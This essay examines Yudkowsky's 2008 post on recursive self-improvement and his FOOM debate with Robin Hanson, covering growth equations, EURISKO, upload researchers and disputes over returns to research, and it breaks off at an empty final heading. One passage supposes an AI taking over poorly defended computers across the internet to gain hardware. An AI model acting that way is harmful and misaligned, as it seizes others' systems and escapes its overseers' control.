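# "Sustained Strong Recursion": Yudkowsky's Argument About Self-Improving AI, Hanson's Replies and Later Evidence

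## The 2008 debate and what Yudkowsky meant by recursion

"Sustained Strong Recursion" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, published on 5 December 2008, during a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly machine intelligence might overtake everything else. Much of its vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's posts of the preceding weeks. He used "recursion" to mean a new feedback loop from the output of an optimizing process back to the design or speed of that same process, and he argued that adding such a loop can change the whole shape of a growth curve.

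Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from mid-November to mid-December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments on them. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Yudkowsky called such a rise "FOOM", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected mainly to the claim that the growth would be local, meaning that it would happen inside one AI or one project rather than across the wider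 economy.

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky disclaimed credit for the idea during the debate, and his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's paper.

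### Improvements that cause improvements

Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to improve smoothly, and he named five things that might cause jumps: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic", his word for tricks that a less clever observer cannot foresee. In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. In his example, farming led people to settle, which brought regular trade, then debts, then records of those debts, which became writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. In a cycle, the same kind of step repeats because each round's output becomes the next round's input.

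Yudkowsky took his example of a cycle from the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated in advance that the pile would reach 1 between its fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. The first self-sustaining reaction had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. With a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

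In self-improvement, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement causes. One improvement causes k more, those cause k² more, and the total is the geometric series 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. A k of 0.5 therefore gives two improvements in total, counting the first, and a k of 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the series stops it. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, since one fission is much like another, whereas a programmer (or a program) cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. Fermi could calculate his k, but nobody has a way to calculate an AI's k from its design. The analogy doesn't provide one and shows only that there is a threshold and that small differences near it matter a great deal.

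### From the problem back to the mind

A cycle needs only output that returns as input. Recursion in Yudkowsky's sense depends also on where the output returns to, and to explain this he sorted the causes behind any solved problem into levels:

1. The metacognitive level is the process that designs the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers and, after some point, possibly the AI.
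2. The cognitive level consists of the algorithms that the mind runs, such as those with which the visual cortex turns light into objects. People use them without being able to inspect them.
3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things. Science and mathematics are his examples.
4. Knowledge is the ordinary sort: how gravity works, how much weight steel can bear.
5. The object level is the problem at hand, say a bridge.

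Yudkowsky admitted that the boundaries between levels are partly arbitrary. Their order matters more, because the levels form a causal tree, and a change near the root affects everything below it. Natural selection shaped brains, brains devised science, science produced a theory of gravity, and engineers used the theory to build the bridge. Very little influence runs back toward the root. A finished bridge doesn't change the engineer's brain or natural selection. Yudkowsky used the term "protected" level for the part of the system that does the optimizing and isn't changed by what it produces. He allowed some exceptions, such as cells and sexual recombination, which were products of evolution that changed how evolution works. He thought them important enough to divide the history of life on Earth into epochs.

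Suppose someone asks a programmer to write a chess program. The programmer draws on knowledge of chess, metaknowledge about how to approach programming problems, and neural circuitry designed by natural selection. A sufficiently advanced AI could do the job in the same way, using its own knowledge and algorithms designed by human programmers. This is not yet recursion, because writing the chess program doesn't change the AI.

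Then someone asks the AI for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. The AI treats this as an object-level problem, as it did chess, but it also uses X for its own memory. If it finds a better algorithm, it can put that algorithm into its own code and so change its cognitive level. Designing the cognitive level was the job of the metacognitive level, which until then meant the programmers. The AI has now done that job by solving an object-level problem, so its object level and its metacognitive level have become the same thing. It then has a better memory to use when it works on the next component of its mind. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the algorithms it thinks with, including those it uses to make improvements.

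People kept telling Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself through farming and science, so FOOM was nothing new. He replied in the collected debate that agriculture fed more people and let some of them become full-time inventors, but the inventors had the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Writing and science changed what people did with their brains, but changed the brains themselves only shallowly. He thought that readers underrate this difference because they can observe their own knowledge and methods through introspection, but not the algorithms underneath. Differences in circuitry become visible only in comparison with other species. Chimpanzees, for example, would not benefit from being told to test their ideas by experiment. Better tools belong in the same category as science, since a tool works on the object level and leaves its user's neural wiring unchanged.

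The chimpanzee is good evidence that the cognitive level matters enormously, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a mind starts to edit that level, because a mind may have full access to its own algorithms and not know how to improve them. Yudkowsky accepted this, and compared a weak AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also did not think that growth above the threshold was unique to machines. He estimated that human knowledge already builds on itself with k above 1 while brains stay roughly constant. He claimed that a mind improving its own cognitive level adds a feedback that history so far does not contain, and that past growth rates are therefore a poor guide to what follows, whether the result is an explosion or a standstill.

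### Three loops that ran down

Every known case of self-improvement had come to a standstill. Yudkowsky (2008) went through three of them in *Recursion, Magic*, the post that introduced recursion, starting with the optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Someone could write such a compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself. But the compiler must not alter what a program does, only how fast it runs. The new compiler therefore makes the same optimizations as the old one in less time, and compiling it again yields no further improvement.

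Yudkowsky noticed a gap in this reasoning. If the compiler has so many possible optimizations to search that it normally runs out of time, a faster version would search more of them and find more improvements. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and assume (unrealistically, as he said) that the gain from each pass is proportional to the work done in it. The second pass does 1.2 times the work and brings the total gain to 20% × 1.2, or 24%. The third brings it to 20% × 1.24, or 24.8%. The limit is the gain x at which x = 0.2 × (1 + x), which is 25%. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so k is 0.2 in this toy case, and unlimited self-application brings the total gain to five percentage points above that of the first pass.

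EURISKO is a more interesting failure. Yudkowsky thought this program, built by Douglas Lenat, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI in existence. In the 1980s Lenat applied it to problems that included circuit design and Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It became champion at Traveller without having fought a human before. EURISKO worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, including heuristics for proposing and revising heuristics, which could be applied to themselves. For instance, it began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat said that most of the conceptual effort went into writing the heuristics so that they could modify one another without breaking. Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive than either humans or natural selection, but its self-improvement still petered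 out.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO lacked insight. It changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures, so it soon used up the good changes within reach. Lenat concluded instead that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and that their architecture matters less than researchers suppose. Hanson found this plausible. Lenat went on to found Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. If Lenat was right, an AI's freedom to rewrite its own algorithms is worth less than Yudkowsky believed, which weakens his argument for FOOM.

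EURISKO alone cannot settle that, and it was not a clean test of a machine working without human help. Lenat let it run overnight, looked at the results in the morning and sometimes removed errors or unpromising heuristics, according to the page on the program at LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. The debaters in 2008 also had to rely on descriptions of the program. Its source code came to light only in November 2023, after Lenat's death, when White_Flame reported finding it among Lenat's old files in a Stanford archive, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The program now runs again on a revived version of the Lisp system for which he wrote it.

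Hanson had used the last of the three cases before Yudkowsky did. He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools further, and keeps the gains to itself until it can take over the world. He suggested that the closest real example was the work of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If this made the UberTool story implausible, he asked, why would the same story be reasonable for a small team of AI minds, or a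 single mind?

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart was "insufficiently recursive". A word processor makes typing easier, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a mouse doesn't improve. Things might have gone differently if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the labour by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would shrink to 2%. A small team also gets most of its progress from the outside world. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity can amount to an overall gain of only 0.5%.

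All these percentages are invented for illustration, and Yudkowsky conceded that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Recursion, Magic* that only reinvestable improvement counts, the kind that goes into tools for making still better tools, and that most office work is not of that kind. This distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a quantity that neither of them had measured.

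Hanson had a more basic complaint in the same comment. He pointed out that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they had previously just inherited, and that each addition to the list of things they can usefully change makes it easier to improve everything else, but that growth rates have rarely jumped. "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" he asked, and he questioned why the name should be reserved for changes to "our mental architecture". Yudkowsky's first long answer, on 1 December, was the account of levels and of the AI that rewrites its own memory. Hanson was unpersuaded, and replied that one can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another instance of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out. Four days later Yudkowsky wrote that they seemed to be stuck on the concept of recursion, and he started over with the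 example of a friend who buys a single bond.

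## Yudkowsky's argument: bonds, chip engineers and researchers who run on chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, he buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year. He plans to spend the $500 and to replace the bond when it matures. He thinks this is recursion because he has used some of his accumulated earnings to raise the rate at which he earns. Yudkowsky replies that the curve of his total earnings has barely changed. After t years he will have earned $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, which is still a straight line, only half a percent steeper. His money raised his earning power once, but nothing he earns from now on will raise it again, so the feedback isn't sustained. Yudkowsky puts the compiler that speeds itself up once in the same category.

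The friend then offers to buy $100 of bonds every year. This bends the line a little, because at 5% each purchase adds $5 to his yearly income, or $50 a year after ten years. But the size of the purchase doesn't depend on how much he has earned. Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 falling out of the sky. If the friend buys exactly $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall doesn't change his later income. Someone who habitually invests half of any money he finds would put $5,000 into bonds and earn $250 more every year, part of which he could also invest. Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is whether adding to what has already accumulated raises the later rate.

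Investing 0.1% of all earnings, including coupons, barely passes the test. The $10,000 would now lead to $10 of new bonds, which would pay another 50 cents a year. Yudkowsky accepts that this feedback is sustained but calls it extremely weak and says any stronger recursion would easily outpace it. The growth is exponential, but at 0.1% of 5% a year, the friend's income would take about 14,000 years to double.

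His next idea is to invest a single dollar and reinvest everything it earns. The only problem with this loop is that it starts with too little money. Transaction costs would probably use up the dollar, and even without them, the dollar would take about 236 years to grow to $100,000 at 5% a year.

The plan that finally works starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5%. The friend rolls over the principal and reinvests 80% of the coupons, so in the first year he receives $5,000, spends $1,000 and reinvests $4,000. If y is the value of his bonds, its growth rate is dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y. The solution is y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t), which doubles about every 17 years. Recursion is "strong" in Yudkowsky's sense if the loop carries a gain forward at a rate that matters on the timescale in question, so even an ordinary 4% return can qualify.

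### Feeding a curve back into itself

Yudkowsky turned the parable into a general rule. Suppose a process has output y = F(t) after time t. If the output instead sets its own rate of growth, then dy/dt = F(y). The straight line y = At becomes dy/dt = Ay, whose solution is the exponential e^(At). In the comments he added that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, one with the feedback and one without, rather than a property of a single system.

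The rule needs more care than he gave it. A is an income in dollars a year in y = At, but a rate of return in dy/dt = Ay. The friend's rate of return is 0.04, and a bond's return cannot be worked out from its owner's salary. Predicting how a process would grow with feedback therefore requires knowing how its output affects the rate, as well as its observed growth curve. Yudkowsky's second example provides this information because its output is a speed.

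Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and more loosely the speed of computers, doubles about every 18 months. He considered it a distraction in predicting when AI would arrive and used it only as an illustration. He used the commenter Tim Tyler to represent the view that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He tested this view by applying the windfall test to Intel. He imagined its engineers in 2008 either using only 1998 computers or receiving 2018 computers in sealed boxes, which would give them the speed but none of the knowledge. If computing power controlled the pace of research, the old machines would slow progress to its 1998 rate, measured in transistors added per year. The new ones would produce a doubling every 1.8 months until the engineers caught up with 2018.

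Yudkowsky expected neither. He guessed that a doubling would take 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because he thought Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its own computing. He had never worked at Intel, and a former Intel employee disputed the guess in the comments.

The guess can be used to estimate the strength of the loop. Ten years contain between six and seven doublings, so the engineers' computers would be about 100 times faster or slower, and the pace of their research would change by about 6%. If that pace varies as a power of computing speed, the exponent is about 0.012, compared with 1 for researchers who ran on the computers themselves.

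### The researchers move onto the chips

Yudkowsky then supposed that the researchers are uploads, human minds run as software, and that they run on the chips their own factories produce. Everyone else runs on these chips too, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. Robots improve on the same schedule, so the researchers can act and observe as fast as they think. Physical limits are still far away, and since the brain works in parallel, chips with more processors make an upload faster even if each processor is no faster. The economy is otherwise unchanged.

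If researchers run on chips, the future of Moore's law depends on whether its 18-month doubling time is sidereal (measured by the calendar) or subjective (measured by the time researchers experience). The two are the same for biological engineers, so the historical record fits equally well with chip speed doubling every 18 calendar months or after every 18 months of thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky preferred the subjective version because research, rather than the passage of calendar time, causes chips to improve.

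In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law, with no change of pace, past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds that powerful would not speed up the trend. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as minds got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He had no direct measurement of the difficulty either, so his view rests on an argument about causes.

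Let R be the research curve, which gives the speed s of computers after a certain amount of research time. In the ordinary world s = R(t) = e^t, with time in suitable units. For the uploads the relevant time is y, the total subjective time that has passed, so s = R(y) = e^y. But s is also the rate at which they live through subjective time. Putting the two together gives

dy/dt = e^y.

Rewriting this as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, so y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, subjective time and computing speed both go to infinity. If the uploads begin at human speed with y = 0, then C is 1 and the computing speed is 1/(1 − t).

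One unit of time here is the time in which speed would ordinarily grow by a factor of e, which is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The uploads' growth therefore diverges about 26 months after they start. The post also describes the process in steps, with speeds doubling after 18 months, then after another 9 because the researchers now think twice as fast, then after 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. The two figures differ because the stepwise account has the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster chips. In the equation, they benefit from every small improvement immediately, so the first doubling takes only 13 months.

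The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the equation to formalise an idea of the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity". In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. If computers alone produce new knowledge, then dW/dt = e^W, and W becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec got the same result when he added a constant human contribution.

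The uploads pass the windfall test easily. If they received chips from six doublings ahead, with their knowledge unchanged, they would immediately do research 64 times as fast in calendar time. They would notice little change, except that the planets would appear to move more slowly. Designing such chips on their own would take them nine subjective years. Starting from human speed, that is about 26 calendar months without the windfall and less than two with it.

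Yudkowsky's guess about Intel can go into the same equation. If research speeds up only as the 0.012th power of computing speed, growth still diverges after 26/0.012 months, or about 180 years, provided R stays exponential for that long. In this model, the only difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them is how long growth takes to diverge. That fits his remark about the man who invests 0.1% of his earnings, whom any stronger recursion would outrun.

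R will not stay exponential forever, and Yudkowsky worked through a case in which it stalls. Suppose that chips designed by biological engineers would have stopped improving in 2020 and started again after a breakthrough in 2030. The uploads would also need ten years of work to find the breakthrough, but those would be subjective years, at whatever speed they had reached. If they started at human speed in 2008, they would reach the stagnation after eight doublings, running at 256 times human speed, and get through it in about two weeks. If they met the same obstacle on their first day, it would delay them by ten calendar years. Yudkowsky said in the comments that a process like this can be stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded.

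### When growth becomes infinite

Whether a self-feeding process diverges in finite time depends on F. A process growing at the rate F(y) takes time dy/F(y) to grow by a small step dy, so the time it needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/F(y) from the starting value upward. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, gives the exact condition, associated with Osgood, that growth diverges in finite time if and only if this integral is finite. For the uploads, the integral of e^(−y) from 0 to infinity is 1, which agrees with the solution above. For the bonds, the integral of 1/(0.04y) is infinite, so compound interest never diverges in finite time.

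Some cases near the boundary come from Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. The table sets them beside Yudkowsky's.

| dy/dt | y at t = 0 | Solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y | 0 | t²/4 | slower than exponential |
| y | 1 | e^t | exponential |
| y(1 + ln y) | 1 | e^(e^t − 1) | faster than exponential, always finite |
| y^1.1 | 1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | infinite at t = 10 |
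| y² | 1 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |
| e^y | 0 | −ln(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |

Any power above 1 is enough to make y infinite in finite time, although the date gets later as the power approaches 1. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) lists a necessary condition for such divergence, which is that F(y)/y increases without limit. This condition isn't sufficient, because F(y) = y(1 + ln y) meets it but y remains finite at every finite time.

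An exponential R is therefore a far stronger assumption than the argument requires, and it is hard to defend. Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic". The formula assumes that every discovery is independent of the others, so that the gains from a better algorithm, chip layout and circuit multiply together. In practice, much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. When Moravec weakened the assumption, he found that growth still diverged with V = W² and slowed to an exponential only with V = W.

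Another reason for doubt is that Yudkowsky took R from a period in which each engineer thought at a constant speed but the number of engineers grew. He wrote in 2013 that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. If research input and chip speed both grow exponentially, then speed is a power of cumulative input, s = y^r, rather than an exponential of it. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times speed doubles when cumulative research doubles. A fixed population of uploads would then follow dy/dt = y^r, which diverges in finite time only if r is above 1. Yudkowsky also observed that computing power had doubled faster than the investment in it, which would put r above 1, so his conclusion would still hold. But it would depend on the measured value of r, and his figure of 26 months would no longer follow.

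Yudkowsky was right that recursive processes with sublinear returns don't explode, but he was wrong to tell Hanson that they would be slower than the original processes. Take F(t) = √t. The recursive version is dy/dt = √y, which grows as t²/4 once y is above zero. It trails √t at first, overtakes it at about t = 2.5, and is soon far larger. The same happens with the logarithm, one of his own examples. Starting from any y above 1, dy/dt = ln y eventually grows roughly as t ln t, which is much faster than ln t. If F has no upper limit, the recursive process keeps gaining speed and eventually outgrows any straight line, whereas a sublinear F(t) eventually falls below a straight line.

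Logarithmic returns do halt self-improvement in a different setup, which Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle" in 2013. An AI invests a fixed amount of work w in itself and gains ln(w). Adding that gain to its work raises the gain to ln(w + ln(w)), and so on. With w = 100, the successive gains are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65. This AI resembles the compiler, since each pass replaces the result of the one before. In the differential equation, research continues every year and its results accumulate. A forecast of logarithmic returns is therefore incomplete without a claim about whether the gains accumulate.

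Nobody in this discussion expected a literal infinity. Yudkowsky pointed out that infinite computation in finite time would require a different kind of physics, and he expected Moore's law to slow and finally stop as chips approached the physical limits. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such infinities to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark where the theories stop applying. A growth model that goes to infinity may still correctly describe the years before it breaks down, and Sandberg would judge it by how well it fits past and present growth.

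### Faster minds and smarter minds

Yudkowsky said his scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He didn't explain how a whole civilisation could start running at computer speed all at once. He also ignored the possibility that cheaper computing would let people run more researchers, or pay extra for faster ones. According to Sandberg, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff included growth in the number of researchers in a 1985 model. Solomonoff assumed that a fixed budget buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper, and that a larger research community shortens the time in which computing power per dollar doubles. Growth in this model also diverges, so adding researchers can produce the same kind of feedback as speeding them up. In Sandberg's examples, cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the time until divergence less than five times as long.

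Slow equipment is a greater difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that if sensors and robotic hands hold research back, one should replace R with the curve for their improvement and solve the equation again. By 2013 he thought that these technologies improve more slowly than computers, and that on existing trends the uploads would soon be waiting for clumsy robots to finish their experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would get no more telescope time. But he also noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that people's thinking limits them more than their instruments do. He added that investment would flow to better robotic hands once hands became the bottleneck. Building equipment takes longer than rewriting software, however, so the delay might remain.

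Yudkowsky's main reservation was that the model includes faster minds but not smarter ones. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one, because more time doesn't make up for a worse design. He expected that someone would soon start altering the uploads to make them smarter, and that they would then alter themselves further. At seventeen, he had asked people what happens to Moore's law when computers do the research. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, because an AI could improve its algorithms or spread onto existing machines before a new chip factory could be built. The post gives no function F for a mind that improves its own algorithms, which was the case he cared about.

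## Hanson's objections and the points on which the two part

Hanson accepted that growth feeds on itself. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, posted the day before Yudkowsky's parable of the bonds, he pointed out that in ordinary economies each kind of growth makes the others easier. A larger population contains more people who can innovate. Cheaper transport lets industries serve bigger markets, tougher equipment lets people farm and mine in new places, and cheaper information storage lets firms study more of what they do. Yet the economy as a whole usually grows at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one.

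Two quantities can speed each other up forever without growing faster than exponentially. Suppose that x and y each grow in proportion to the other, so that dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx. Both settle into exponential growth at the rate √(ab), and adding more factors of this kind changes only the rate. Growth can be faster than exponential if the factors multiply each other's effects. If dx/dt = xy and dy/dt = xy, for example, and both start at 1, then x and y become infinite at t = 1. Hanson complained in *Wrapping Up* that Yudkowsky had picked two things that speed each other up and left out everything else, including diminishing returns. A real explosion would need a loop much stronger than all the forces that dampen it.

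Hanson did expect another jump. By his count human history contains three, and he thought the pattern suggested watching for a fourth within the next century. The transition would last several years and make growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. An economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every two months, or even in less than a week. But he expected the whole world to share in the jump, as it eventually had with farming and industry. His one exception was that the growth might be local if the new barriers to sharing information were more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than like those that farming and industry had faced.

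### What counts as recursion

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson offered Yudkowsky two definitions of "recursive." If it means accelerating growth, he argued, nobody had yet shown that sped-up researchers would be recursive. If it means a loop of factors that reinforce one another, such loops are common and need not accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted neither definition and returned to his comparison of a system with and without a new feedback loop.

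Hanson thought that his own examples also contained new loops. Better transport lets more people trade, which supports a more specialised economy. Transport itself becomes more specialised as a result, and so improves faster. He also asked how Engelbart could be insufficiently recursive if recursion is something a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had yielded too little further engineering ability. He said the question for Intel was whether better computers would speed up its progress "tremendously" or have only "small fractional effects". Hanson replied that he didn't know what distinguished tremendous effects from small ones, and that a definition from a very simple model might not apply to realistic ones.

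Hanson was right that the words "sustained strong recursion" mark no natural boundary, because a weaker loop in Yudkowsky's model only delays the explosion. The returns to research, r, would give a boundary at r = 1, but neither man had a measured value for it.

### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from two long trends. Brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace under roughly constant natural selection. Human knowledge and technology then grew exponentially or slightly faster, while brains stayed roughly the same. In an AI that redesigns itself, knowledge would also improve the intelligence that produces it. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to stall almost at once, as EURISKO did, or to improve explosively. Improvement at a pace comfortable for humans would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he considered very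 unlikely.

Yudkowsky thought that evidence from biology made the keyhole even harder to hit. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that evolution's blind search had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He asked whether any literature supported the claim, and Yudkowsky didn't know of any.

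Hanson's main reply was a comparison with start-ups, whose business plans are notorious for "hockey stick" sales forecasts that stay nearly flat and then rise steeply. He imagined a founder who examines many models of demand and finds that almost all fall into either a slow class, in which investors lose most of their million dollars, or a fast class, in which they make billions. The founder concludes that even a 0.1% chance of being in the fast class justifies the investment. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Explosive models may make up half of an abstract space of models and still describe almost no real cases.

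Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, but said the existence of Microsoft and Google shows that no universal law forbids such growth. He added that many things that slow human organisations, such as poor incentives, regulation and taxes, would not apply inside a single mind. Hanson's more basic objection was that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones tend to be harder to find. Yudkowsky wondered why the easy improvements to a mind should run out at or before the human level, when human thinking has so many visible flaws. He guessed that scientists could reach key insights a thousand times faster if they stopped following false leads and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

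The keyhole argument can also be checked mathematically. Let y be an AI's capability, starting at 1, and let dy/dt = y^p, with time in years. Capability initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, and p is how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

| p | Time to grow tenfold | Time for the next hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 57 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 7 months |
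| 2 | 11 months | 5 weeks |

Only p = 1 gives a steady exponential, so Yudkowsky was right that it would be a coincidence if today's kind of growth continued. But growth at a human pace doesn't depend on that coincidence. Growth doesn't stall in any of these cases, and even at p = 2, where it reaches infinity in a finite time, the first tenfold gain takes most of a year. The early pace depends mainly on the starting rate, and an AI that has only just begun to contribute to its own improvement starts at roughly the rate its human researchers have set. Yudkowsky's case is stronger for the later stages, because at p = 2 each further hundredfold gain takes a hundredth of the time of the one before.

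Another reason Yudkowsky expected sudden changes was that an AI might acquire a lot of hardware at once. In his example, an AI on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the changes it has in mind, but it then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast, which would still leave five years of work. But he added that each later improvement would now run on far more hardware and so be more likely to lead to others, which could push k above 1.

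A week later Yudkowsky restated his keyhole argument in terms of timescales. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and 10^19 in a century. He argued that nothing in physics singles out this range, so an AI's rise would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and a faster AI would overtake the slow ones. This assumes that an AI's timescale is unrelated to ours. An AI that has to wait for chips, electricity and experiments runs partly on human time, which makes the range between a week and a century much more likely than its width suggests. Yudkowsky soon allowed that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson replied that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

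Opinion has since moved toward the middle of the range. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still find an overnight explosion plausible, and the scenario it examines has three years of AI progress happening in one. The path so far also looks unlike the one Yudkowsky thought most likely. In 2008 he wrote that it would count against him to some degree if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without much self-improvement on its part. 80,000 Hours describes OpenAI's progress from GPT-4, which was bad at mathematics and science, to GPT-5, which can beat doctoral students on known scientific questions. The models' abilities are too uneven to place on a single scale, but people did most of the work of improving them, rather than the models themselves.

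### Tested models and new ones

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what kind of reasoning to trust. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases, where evidence is plentiful, and apply only those that work there to distant ones. He preferred ideas from growth economics because hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing them with data. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer in that position might not have had enough evidence.

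Yudkowsky also thought that past data are a weaker guide to the future than Hanson supposed, because several theories may fit the same data but predict different futures. One theory in growth economics, for instance, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Taking N ideas three at a time gives N!/(3!(N − 3)!) combinations, so a hundred ideas yield 161,700. According to Yudkowsky, the economists then used only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that consequence would fit the data equally well.

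Hanson offered his unpublished paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* as an early, crude attempt of the right kind. It applies a simple growth model to an economy with computer-based workers. Hanson said he had used "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice, to explain Moore's law within the model. Yudkowsky thought the paper took Moore's law as given and only made labour cheaper, without considering minds that think faster than humans.

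Hanson defended the way such models handle labour. The simplest ones use a single quantity that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He said that a model that includes only speed assumes everything else stays constant. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers cannot do in one year what the original group would do in a hundred, because science builds on earlier results. If, for example, output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, having 100 times as many multiplies output by 10, while making them 100 times as fast multiplies it by 100. Yudkowsky added that the owner of chips a hundred times as fast can run the same researchers faster, run more of them, or mix the two, so the best choice must be at least as good as speeding everyone up.

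Hanson accepted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately. This concession mattered because a single quantity of labour doesn't distinguish faster researchers from more researchers, and the upload scenario depends on that distinction. But Yudkowsky's minimum holds only if equipment and experiments speed up along with thinking. His model of uploads was also no better tested than Hanson's paper, and he claimed little more than that the two were equal in this respect.

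### What Jed Harris said about Intel

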